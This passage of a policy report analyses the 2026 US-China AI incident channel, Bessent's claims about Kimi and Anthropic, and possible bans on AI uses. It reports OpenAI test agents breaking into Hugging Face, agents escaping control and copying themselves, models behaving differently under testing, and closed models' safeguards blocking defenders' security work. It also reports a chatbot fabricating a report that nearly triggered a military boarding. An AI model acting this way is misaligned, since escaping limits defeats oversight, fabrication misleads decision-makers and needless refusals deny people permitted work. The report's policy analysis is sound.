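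Without the limit, the channel could cover far more than Bessent proposed. A fault in a Chinese open-weight model that made thousands of American hospital records unreliable would clearly be an AI incident, though Washington might not call it a national security matter. But the channel would be unworkable if both governments reported every incident. The British Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July alone, or about ten a day, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary by Wang Zhiyuan on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). No government would report that many cases to a rival. In practice each will choose its own threshold, and neither will know the other's.

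Wang Zhiyuan considers this the main unresolved issue. He says the dialogue is settled but the channel is still a concept, because the two sides have not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. He says Beijing insists on reciprocity, so that Washington cannot decide alone. The same concern may explain why the limit disappeared from both texts. If the negotiators could not agree on a definition within four days, it was easiest to publish the agreement without one. Neither government has confirmed this.

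The commentary also describes a case that shows why the definition matters. On 18 September, CNN reported that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot in the spring, during the US-Iran conflict, to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis, and the military called off the operation. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

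That was an AI incident under this report's definition, because the system's error threatened serious harm. It is unclear whether it would count as one under the Washington agreement. American officials might call it an analyst's mistake that a colleague caught in time, and therefore an internal matter. Chinese officials would surely want to know that American forces had nearly boarded one of their ships because of something a chatbot made up. Washington would have found it painful to send this warning, because it would have had to admit both the error and the plan to board the ship. The near-boarding is also the sort of event Xiao had in mind when he wrote about malfunctions that look like attacks.

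CNN's report on the ship incident may have made the proposal easier to accept, but it is unlikely to have been the origin. Preparations for the AI talks began months before the report, and American officials were already raising ideas about sharing information on cyberattacks in early September. Wang Zhiyuan suggests that the incident led to the channel, but his only evidence is that the New York talks began two days after the report. Neither government has connected the incident to the channel.

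Another change attracted less comment. Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism in New York, but the presidents agreed on a communication channel. Notification implies that a government is expected to report an incident, whereas a channel only gives it a way to do so. The change may not be significant, since Bessent himself reportedly presented the mechanism as a communication channel. But Beijing would have preferred the new wording if it wanted to receive warnings without a duty to send them.

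### What Greer said about the results

US Trade Representative Greer reportedly played down the meeting, confirming that there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The evidence for this quotation is weak because Mills writes for a minor AI news site and Al Jazeera's account of its interview with Greer on Friday does not contain the remark. Mills also describes the outcome as an agreement to continue the dialogue and discuss a notification mechanism, which is less than the White House had announced several hours before the article appeared.

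If Greer did say it, he may have been speaking before the fact sheet came out late on Friday night. He could also have meant it literally, since the presidents only approved ideas from Sunday, when Bessent proposed the mechanism and both sides discussed a dialogue. The remark would still be misleading, because the approval itself was new, and five days earlier only one government had publicly wanted an incident channel.

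Greer, one of the officials who had negotiated with Beijing, discussed the purpose of the channel in his better-documented comments that day. He told Al Jazeera that "there isn't a department of AI" in any government, so officials with a problem may not know whom to call. He compared the idea to the link between the Kremlin and the White House during the Cold War. His comments explain why a point of contact is necessary, but neither text names one.

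### A first step or a minimal gesture

The most favourable assessments treated the agreement as a beginning. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts thought the AI channel might prove more consequential than the extension of the tariff truce. This is possible, since the extension added only two months, to 10 January 2027, but it took effect when the channel did not yet exist. Shenzhen News went further and called exchanges between the two leading AI powers a blessing for humanity.

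Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, gave a more specific reason for optimism. Relations had depended heavily on the two presidents getting along, but he told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), that the attention to working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Other experts, in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), similarly valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The argument is sound, but it depends on working-level contact, which for AI in late September consisted of two trade negotiators with many other duties and a date in November.

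Others were unimpressed. Semafor's *Trump-Xi meeting light on substance* (Talcott and Mueller, 2026) reported that few details had emerged from the White House. Semafor published it on Thursday afternoon, more than a day before the fact sheet, so the headline fairly describes what officials had disclosed by then and cannot be a judgement on the channel. A *Manila Times* report did take the fact sheet into account and still described the visit as marked "more by pomp than substance", according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In their summary to *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a collection of expert comments, ChinaFile's editors count the AI dialogue among the results but list competition over technology among the questions the presidents left unresolved.

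Shannon Tiezzi, editor-in-chief of *The Diplomat*, also saw few results. In *CEIAS Considers* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues 2026), she named the Board of Trade as the biggest practical one, because it was finally preparing to cut tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods. The White House announced that both boards from the May meeting were now operating, but Tiezzi writes that the other, the Board of Investment, had still produced no results. The same two presidents had announced both boards four months earlier, on subjects that the negotiators knew far better than AI, so this mixed record is useful evidence about how much to expect from the incident channel.

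Those who call the outcome a first step can argue that it had to be small. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as valuable for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together". If she is right, the two governments could not have agreed to restrict frontier models in September 2026, and the channel should not be judged against such an agreement. The 2024 meeting in Geneva is a fairer comparison. In Washington the two governments published nearly the same sentences and named a month for their next meeting, whereas after Geneva they published separate summaries with little in common and set no date to meet again.

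One of Xi's aims for the visit was probably to ease American restrictions on technology, according to Björn Jerdén, director of the Swedish National China Centre. Xi got a dialogue and a channel, which Jerdén counts as progress in cooperation, but no relaxation of export controls. Greer repeated on Friday that the negotiations did not cover the most advanced chips, which he called the "crown jewels of American technology".

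Beijing accepted the American proposal without any visible US concession on chips, which partly answers the question the New York talks had left open, of what it would demand in return. It did so even though, as 虎嗅网 recounts, three US agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies on 8 September of distilling American models. Either Chinese officials saw some value in an incident channel for its own sake, or they judged that agreeing to an undefined one committed them to nothing. The published texts fit both explanations. The second would be worse for the channel, since China would then have little reason to help define it.

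The US commitment was also open to doubt. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States supported dialogue on super intelligence but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. A bilateral channel falls well short of global governance, although a common definition of an AI incident, or a duty to report one, would look a little more like a rule. On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

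Trump was speaking about regulation and did not withdraw from the channel. He also said that the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways". But his administration now had to write the procedure, and his remarks about regulation had made it harder to persuade American AI companies to report embarrassing failures so that the government could pass them on to China.

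## Bessent's claim that Kimi passed Chinese data to Anthropic

Four days after Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, Bessent offered an explanation of why Beijing had been willing to talk. In an interview Axios published on 3 October 2026, he said Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open-weight models were. He said one of the things that changed their minds was an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying the incident had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology".

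Kimi is a chatbot and a family of models from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. In mid-July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the best American models on some measures, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic, which develops Mythos and the other Claude models, does not offer Claude in China. It has accused Moonshot of distillation since February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic slams Chinese AI firms for harvesting data from its Claude chatbot* (2026) reported that Anthropic said then that Moonshot had used fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

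Brown's article links the passage about Kimi to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat intelligence report published on 10 September. The report describes a leak of sensitive Chinese data that differs somewhat from the one Bessent described.

### What Anthropic documented

Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude instead of processing them with Kimi. Moonshot presented Claude's answers to the customers as Kimi's and kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. The requests went through a reseller network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

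In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests this way. Anthropic also attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot, but that figure covers all the traffic Anthropic classes as distillation, and the company does not say how much of it came from customers.

Anthropic judges that one customer was probably affiliated with China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). That customer submitted surveillance records of a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The records included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. Another customer, an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, disclosed code and working login credentials from several major Chinese firms.

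DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, similarly relayed its customers' requests in July. Those requests exposed a Chinese technology company's plans for its main AI programme and details of a police tool for comparing people's movements with police records. They also contained working credentials for a database at a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry.

To find such campaigns, Anthropic looks for irregular activity and technical data that connect accounts to reseller networks, then tries to trace the traffic to a particular organisation. It says it attributes the campaigns to specific Chinese laboratories with high confidence, but it describes its method only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check how it linked the 5,380 accounts to Moonshot.

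Anthropic could see what the requests contained because they arrived on its own systems, but it had to infer who had written them. It says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and wants governments to treat distillation as a serious threat. These are reasons for some caution about how Anthropic characterises the campaign, but they do not make it likely that the company invented the camera footage.

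### Where Bessent's version differs

Taiwanese reports make a more dramatic claim than Brown's article, which mentions only "sensitive" data. 張 (2026), in *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫*, paraphrases Bessent as saying that Kimi had sometimes sent PLA weapons plans to Anthropic and that all of this was now public information. 三立新聞網's *美財長：中國AI模型Kimi蒸餾 洩漏解放軍武器計畫* reports the remark in similar words, so the two reports may share a source. The translation may also have made Bessent's remark stronger than it was.

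| Point | Bessent | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Chinese data reached Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with examples | Confirmed by the recipient |
| Who sent it | Kimi, the model | Moonshot, the company | Differs |
| PLA material | Weapons plans, in the Taiwanese paraphrases | Surveillance records from a probable PLA user | Weapons plans have no known public source |
| Kimi says it is Claude | Yes | Claude answered some requests made to Kimi | Possible explanation |
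| Effect on Beijing | Officials saw how powerful the technology is | Not discussed | Unproven |

Anthropic's account of Moonshot does not mention weapons plans. The closest thing in it is the footage from outside military sites, which Bessent may have misremembered. He could also have been drawing on intelligence, but he reportedly said the information was public.

Another American official's account of Moonshot also differed from Anthropic's. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, calls Fable 5 Anthropic's most powerful model. In September Anthropic said the vast majority of the relayed requests in the ten-day sample had gone to Opus, a less advanced line of models. It described an attempt on Fable only in its account of another Chinese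 developer, Zhipu.

The more important difference is that people at Moonshot set up the service that passed requests to Claude. Kimi did not process those requests or send anything on its own initiative. Moonshot's managers could have ended the leak by switching off the forwarding. If Kimi had sent military data abroad without instructions, engineers would have needed to find out why and stop every copy of the model.

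This may also explain part of Bessent's claim about Kimi's identity. He told Axios that Kimi "thinks" it is Claude and tells users so, a remark that the Chinese site Guancha also reported. A model trained on Claude's answers can learn to call itself Claude, but some customers who asked Kimi what it was may have been talking to Claude.

The leak is weak evidence that Kimi is powerful, because if Moonshot gave its customers Claude's answers in place of Kimi's, it presumably thought Claude's were better, or at least worth collecting. Chinese officials would have learned from the leak that a domestic AI service could quietly hand military and industrial data to an American company, which is a good reason to worry about AI but not the reason Bessent gave.

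### How Beijing and Moonshot responded

The Chinese government did not publicly answer the claim about the data. Guancha's report on Bessent's interview quoted a commerce ministry statement from 10 September, which said that American accusations of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law and that Washington was politicising a normal technical and commercial matter. The ministry was replying to US agencies that had accused six Chinese companies two days earlier, and it did not address whether Moonshot had sent its customers' data abroad. A foreign ministry spokeswoman had warned against false accusations on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its findings.

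The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was investigating both companies. According to a summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik, officials visited the companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to find out how serious the leak was. The officials feared that the companies had exposed military, police and corporate data to the Americans and broken Chinese data security rules.

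Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) adds that the regulator first summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report, then concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek. By 22 September neither had commented publicly, and the regulator had not decided on a penalty. Stan is wrong to say that all seven had relayed customers' requests. Anthropic says that three of them, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, fed their users' conversations into Claude. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report, correctly describes the live routing as an allegation against Moonshot and DeepSeek.

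The investigation is the best public support for Bessent's claim that the incident mattered in Beijing. The choice of targets also suggests that officials were alarmed more by the leaked data than by how much Chinese companies could learn from Claude. If learning from Claude had been the main concern, officials would have had most reason to look at Alibaba, which had run by far the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges. But Stan reports that Alibaba was not the regulator's focus. The regulator focused on Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the three companies that had passed on sensitive customer data. In Anthropic's examples, theirs were the only leaks that included Chinese military or police material.

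The dates are evidence against a larger role for the leak. In 張's paraphrase, Bessent says the Chinese had woken up over the previous 60 days, which puts the start of the change in early August, more than a month before Anthropic published its report. Beijing may have learned of the leak earlier, but there is no public evidence that it did. The two governments had also been preparing AI talks since the spring. The leak could still have made Chinese officials more receptive in New York, where they met Bessent ten days after the report came out. Bessent may have been repeating what Vice Premier He Lifeng told him there, which outsiders cannot verify.

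### Do open-weight models endanger China?

Bessent's broader argument does not depend on the leak. He said that Chinese models are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and that anyone in the world can import them "without guardrails". A criminal group could download such a model, remove any safeguards and use it against a Chinese bank as easily as an American one. Bessent told Brown that he and He Lifeng had discussed AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Open-weight models make attacks by such groups harder to contain, because no company can see what the attackers are doing or close their accounts.

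Anthropic's research gives the argument some support. The company found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, so distillation could produce an open-weight model with some of Claude's abilities and few of its restrictions.

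How much danger this creates depends on the model. Bessent's percentages do not refer to any particular test. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that American and British government institutes examined Kimi K3's cyber abilities in July and found them significantly below those of other frontier models. That weakens his argument as it applied to Kimi K3 that summer, but it is less reassuring about later models, because Bessent had said in April that American AI was only three to six months ahead, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).

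Beijing has strong reasons to keep supporting open models anyway. DW explains that American chip controls pushed Chinese companies towards cheaper models that are good enough for most purposes, and Xi had championed open-source AI in July. Chinese officials could also suspect Bessent's motives, because American companies would benefit if Beijing stopped their Chinese competitors from publishing weights. Cheap Chinese models threaten the income of the leading American laboratories, and Bessent's government had considered putting Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist.

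Some evidence suggests that Beijing was reconsidering, but it predates the events Bessent cited. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported on 21 July that China was thinking of limiting foreign access to some of its top models. The motive could have been safety, but it could equally have been to stop rivals from using China's best technology. Nobody can confine a published model to one country, so such limits would probably stop companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models.

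The probable PLA user and the engineer could also have prevented the leak by downloading an open-weight Kimi model and running it on their own computers. Instead, they sent their data to a service that Moonshot controlled, so Moonshot could forward it. For an army or a state-owned company worried about foreigners seeing its data, the incident is a reason to use open models, which is nearly the opposite of Bessent's conclusion.

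Beijing also fears that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information. Brown writes that China's spy chief warned in September that adversaries could use AI for information and "cognitive" warfare against the government, threatening political and ideological stability. In a speech in Texas on 8 September, reported by the Taiwanese site yam News, Bessent suggested that China's leaders might be afraid that AI could threaten their rule. An open-weight model adds to that fear because a user who runs it privately can remove its political censorship along with its other restrictions.

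This fear could have made Beijing want AI talks even if its view of hackers and biological weapons had not changed. It could also complicate the incident channel. If Beijing reported a wave of AI-written criticism of the Party as an AI incident, Washington would see the notification as a request for help with censorship. The two governments can agree fairly easily that a cyberattack on a power grid is dangerous, but they would not agree about political speech, which the texts they published in September do not exclude.

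### Who would have notified whom

The Moonshot leak would be a difficult case for the channel. It fits a broad definition of an AI incident, because a company used an AI system in a way that threatened serious harm to Chinese security. But it also resembles an ordinary data breach, since Moonshot could have done similar damage without AI by secretly storing its customers' files on a foreign server.

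It is also unclear who should have sent the warning. Moonshot knew what it was doing but had good reason to hide it. If each government had to report harm caused by its own companies, the duty would have fallen on Beijing, which may not have known about the leak and whose data was at risk. Washington would have been the natural sender if each government had to warn the other of any danger it learned about. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, so American officials may have heard about the leak before Chinese officials did.

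They would have had little incentive to pass it on. A notification would have revealed to Beijing that an American company had received footage from outside Chinese military sites, and ended a flow of information that US intelligence agencies might have wanted to continue. A prompt warning would still have helped China, because the engineer's employers and their partners could have changed the exposed credentials before anyone misused them.

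Beijing could read about the leak in a public document that Anthropic released about six weeks after the end of July, the last month included in its count of Moonshot's exchanges. Chinese regulators were investigating within twelve days. Publication served as a notification, although it was slow and depended on a private company's decision to disclose its findings. In DeepSeek's case, some of the exposed credentials belonged to a Russian agency, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not require either government to warn Moscow.

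## Agreeing on prohibited uses of AI models

In the same Axios interview, Bessent suggested that Washington and Beijing could rule out certain uses of AI. Brown's article omits the remark, but Russian news agencies quoted it. RIA Novosti's version (2026), translated back into English, reads, "But I think we can agree on what exactly the models should not do." The agencies quoted no examples.

Bessent's remark about "what the models should not do" was the second half of an answer, and news agencies disagree about the question. According to RIA Novosti, it was about giving China access to American AI technology. According to the Russian state agency TASS, carried by the Azerbaijani site Vesti.az, the interviewer asked whether the two countries should exchange information on what their models can do, and Bessent said "probably not". Stanislav Mamrov (2026), writing for the Russian broadcaster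 Vesti, also reports that Bessent ruled out exchanging data on the capabilities of the newest models. The TASS version is more likely, because the remark follows naturally from a question about what the models can do. That version also raises a problem for Bessent's idea, since a government that doesn't know what a rival's models can do will struggle to check a promise about how the rival uses them.

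### A proposal the presidents had already approved

Brown wrote on 3 October that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. Bessent had already announced that proposal in New York on 20 September, and the White House had announced an agreed incident channel on 25 September. Brown mentioned that Bessent and He Lifeng discussed a channel in September, but not that Trump and Xi then approved one. Stan (2026) repeated in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that the United States "plans to propose" the system.

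Axios may have recorded the interview before the agreement. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) dates Bessent's comments to Friday 2 October, but Axios published another piece from the interview that day, so this may be the release date. His words would make sense if Axios recorded him between 20 and 25 September. However, he told Axios that the laboratories had "come around" to accepting responsibility for their models, which suggests a later recording, because on 21 September he was still accusing them of trying to escape it.

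A better explanation is that Bessent meant the procedure for using the channel. The September texts provide for a channel but don't require anyone to use it. A notification process would supply the missing rules, and he would still have had to propose them to Beijing. This fits RIA Novosti's account, in which he hoped to offer "a kind of notification process" and agree on a channel for it. It also fits his speech in New York in November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he described communication about serious incidents as part of the dialogue the two governments had set up.

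Axios probably presented the next step in a negotiation as a new idea. If so, Beijing had not yet accepted a duty to notify when Bessent gave the interview, and he was confidently predicting that it would.

### Who would enforce a ban in the United States

Each government would have to make its own companies and citizens respect a list of prohibited uses. Bessent wanted the American laboratories to take most of that responsibility. He told Axios that government reviews of models were voluntary, although the administration reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. He called the policy "safe acceleration" and said the country also needed to worry more about "resilience and defense", meaning the protection of critical systems against AI threats.

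When the interviewer raised executives' fears of losing control of their models, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He compared the executives to the fictional serial killer Hannibal Lecter. Vesti reported that he likened them to a murderer who asks others to stop him before he kills again.

He had taken the same position on CNBC the day after the New York talks. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he refused to give the companies a "liability shield" and blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in which agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Liability gives a large company a good reason to be careful, because its victims can find it and it has money to lose. It does much less to deter an anonymous user of a downloaded model, and no company could pay for the damage an epidemic would cause.

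Bessent's advice to slow down has a similar weakness, because a laboratory that slows alone falls behind its competitors. That is why Amodei had asked for government help in coordinating the pace. Altman partly supported Bessent's view when he told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. But Bessent also told Axios that the United States must not lose its lead, because it would lose leverage over China. That lead would shrink if every American laboratory took his advice.

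The main alternative was new federal rules, which Trump had ruled out that week at a meeting with Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives, Sina Finance (2026) reported. He backed self-regulation instead, and supported safety assessments of AI systems by outside bodies under a non-binding agreement.

The US government can, however, compel a laboratory to act. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before letting any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Trump said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had responded "very quickly". Officials could in principle enforce a list of prohibited uses in the same way. Without such orders, an American promise to China would depend on companies' voluntary commitments, whereas China already has mandatory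 rules that it could extend to its developers.

### The Security Council session

Amodei made the most detailed public proposal for such bans ten days before the interview appeared, at a Security Council meeting on AI that France convened on 23 September. Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also addressed the meeting. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), the three spoke amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Amodei and Altman both wanted governments to set safeguards and to prevent any single company or country from monopolising the technology.

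Amodei's plan began with small bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by verification and a global alert system. According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), he also wanted governments to work out how to verify models' capabilities, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. If TASS reported the question correctly, that is close to the exchange Bessent thought unlikely. Altman's request for fast, shared incident reporting was more modest and much closer to what Washington had proposed to Beijing.

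Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted more than either of them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. Bengio also said that AI should "demonstrably" remain under human control. Roytburg notes that Xi's words at the White House the next day closely resembled those of the Council's speakers. But Xi promised human control without saying, as Bengio had, that it should be demonstrable.

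The United States objected most directly. Kratsios, speaking for the White House, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Either country can veto a Council resolution, so the Council could not have imposed Amodei's plan on them. In the remarks Borenstein and Peltz quote, Kratsios did not reject a ban on particular uses, and two governments could agree on one without creating a global body. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband took the opposite side from Kratsios, promising to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

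The Council heard Pakistan's fear of being denied technology. It also heard Delangue object that a few companies and countries might end up controlling AI, which he considered a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Roytburg makes a related point about the companies' motives, since a few rich firms, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. That is a reason to look closely at who writes the tests, though it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

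### Why a banned use is hard to detect

Arms control agreements usually limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles or warheads, but a use of AI may leave nothing to count. The same model can help one person design a vaccine and another design a pathogen, and neither use changes its weights.

That leaves roughly three sources of evidence. Testers can check before release whether a model will help with a prohibited task. The company that runs the model can search its records of user requests. Investigators can also work backwards from the damage, but that is too late for the worst cases.

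Open-weight models weaken the first two methods, because users can retrain a model after the tests and run it where its developer keeps no records. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese laboratories had promoted models that customers can run locally as an answer to security concerns, and that American companies were using them for routine work because they cost much less.

The controls on open-weight models would therefore have to come before publication, and Chinese developers would bear most of the burden. The US could sanction a developer that ignored the rules, but sanctions cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. In July, Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies for distillation, according to SiliconANGLE.

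Testing also raises the problem in Bessent's answer again, because American officials cannot find out whether a Chinese model would help someone build a weapon without learning something about its abilities. By November he had found a partial solution. The dialogue he described in New York would let both sides exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing a test method reveals less than sharing the results. It would help a government test its own models well, but would not tell the other government whether those models had passed.

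### Biological weapons

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, because both countries have already renounced the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids governments to develop or produce them and requires each government to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. An AI agreement would add to the convention only if it imposed requirements on AI developers, such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge and blocking requests for it.

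The convention also shows the risk of putting a ban before verification, as Amodei proposes. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for almost two decades after signing it. A government using AI in such a programme today would run its own copy of a model in a closed laboratory, where no foreign tester or company would see it.

A ban would be easier to enforce against individuals and small groups, at least when they use closed models. A company can notice that a customer keeps asking how to make a virus more infectious, then close the account and alert the police. With an open-weight model, nobody would see those questions. Investigators would have to rely on other traces, such as orders for laboratory equipment or genetic material, which exist whether or not the buyer used AI. A ban should therefore probably cover the release of models that can answer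 such questions, as well as their use.

### Cyberattacks by non-state groups

The protocol that Bessent described in May was aimed at this threat, which both governments can condemn without restricting their own hackers. But criminal groups will not sign an agreement, and hacking is already illegal in both countries, so the agreement would have to require the governments to act against groups on their territory and the companies to keep such groups off their services.

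A ban on using AI for cyberattacks would be easier to monitor than one on using it for biological weapons, because victims often notice a cyberattack. It is harder to establish whether the attacker used AI, which model they used, and whether they were working for a state. If American investigators traced an attack to a Chinese contractor, Washington might call it a violation of the ban by the Chinese government, while Beijing called it an ordinary crime.

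A company can often connect an attack on a closed model to an account, as Anthropic did with the reseller networks in its September report. The June order to Anthropic shows that a government can also decide who gets access to a closed model. Neither method works on a model that attackers have downloaded.

Strict enforcement can also hurt defenders. Delangue told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, his team tried to use closed American models in its defence, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then used an open-weight Chinese model. Finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so a ban that companies enforce by blocking requests will stop some defensive work as well as some attacks. Giving verified defenders broader access could help, but someone would have to decide which Chinese organisations qualify for American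 models and which American organisations qualify for Chinese ones.

### Uncontrolled agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The term "prohibited use" doesn't fit an agent that escapes control very well, since the person who starts it usually doesn't want it to escape. A workable ban would have to cover carelessness, such as testing a model with hacking skills on a computer with an open internet connection. It would apply to developers and anyone else who runs powerful agents, much as safety rules apply to the operator of a chemical plant.

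The operator would normally be the first to know of a breach and would have good reason not to disclose it. An outside victim might see only an intrusion, with no sign of who or what caused it. Bessent insisted that OpenAI's management was responsible for its agents, but a victim can blame a company's management only after identifying the company.

Notification is more useful than prohibition for dealing with accidents. Accidents will happen even if both governments ban them, but a quick warning can limit the damage. Open-weight models make it harder to limit damage this way, because a private user may run an agent that no company or government knows about. If that agent copies itself to other computers, the model's original developer cannot shut it down.

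### Nuclear launch decisions

The only existing agreement between the two countries on what AI must not do concerns nuclear weapons. According to the White House, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The agreement is a statement by the two presidents, not a treaty, and it includes no definitions or means of checking compliance.

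This commitment is far simpler than the others because it binds only the two governments. No company or criminal group has nuclear missiles. The governments also gave up little by making it, since few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to launch. A government that feared an enemy could kill its leaders in a surprise attack might be an exception, because it would have a motive to automate retaliation.

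Neither side could easily detect a breach. Nuclear states guard their launch procedures closely, and the software runs on closed military networks. Even an inspector who watched an officer approve a launch in the command centre might not be able to tell whether the officer had made a judgement or merely confirmed a computer's recommendation. Open-weight models make little difference to enforcement, since the armed forces control the weapons whichever model they use. But these models do let a military run a capable model without its developer's knowledge, so the developer could not report a breach.

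The statement also covers only the final decision. AI can still analyse satellite images, interpret a radar signal or estimate an enemy's intentions, and a human who acts on a false report is still formally in control. The American operation against the Chinese cargo ship nearly went ahead on the basis of such a report.

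## From the agreement to the Shenzhen meeting

The September texts gave the two governments until November to hold their next exchange on AI but set no deadline for the incident channel. On 6 October the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, hosted a discussion of what the governments could do first. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the speakers spent more time on a workable first stage than on whether a broad agreement was possible.

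### What specialists wanted from November

Kyle Chan, who studies China at Brookings, proposed what he called "selective sharing". The two sides would begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, without first negotiating exactly what each had to disclose. Even a trial using only public information, which Beijing could already read in American news reports, would show whether anyone answers, how long translation takes, and whether both sides mean the same thing by "incident". The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have suited such a trial, because it was already public and involved no accusation against China. But the trial could not show whether either government would share embarrassing information that the other did not already have.

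Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He wanted engineers to compare methods for measuring the risk of losing control of a model and for testing models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes, or sealed computer environments, that reliably contain the risky models developers try out in them. Neither government would have to promise restraint in return. Such exchanges could prevent some incidents, which a notification mechanism cannot do.

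James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not the right framework. The two countries see the risks differently, he said, and lack the data that arms control negotiators need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

Chan also wanted the talks to stay official, because people in China know they may take part when top leaders in Beijing approve. This matters particularly for incident reports, because a Chinese engineer who told an American counterpart about an accident without permission would be taking a serious personal risk.

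In the discussion, Sheehan said a meaningful result of the November talks would be turning them into a structured, continuing dialogue or finding a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan hoped for both and thought both were feasible.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

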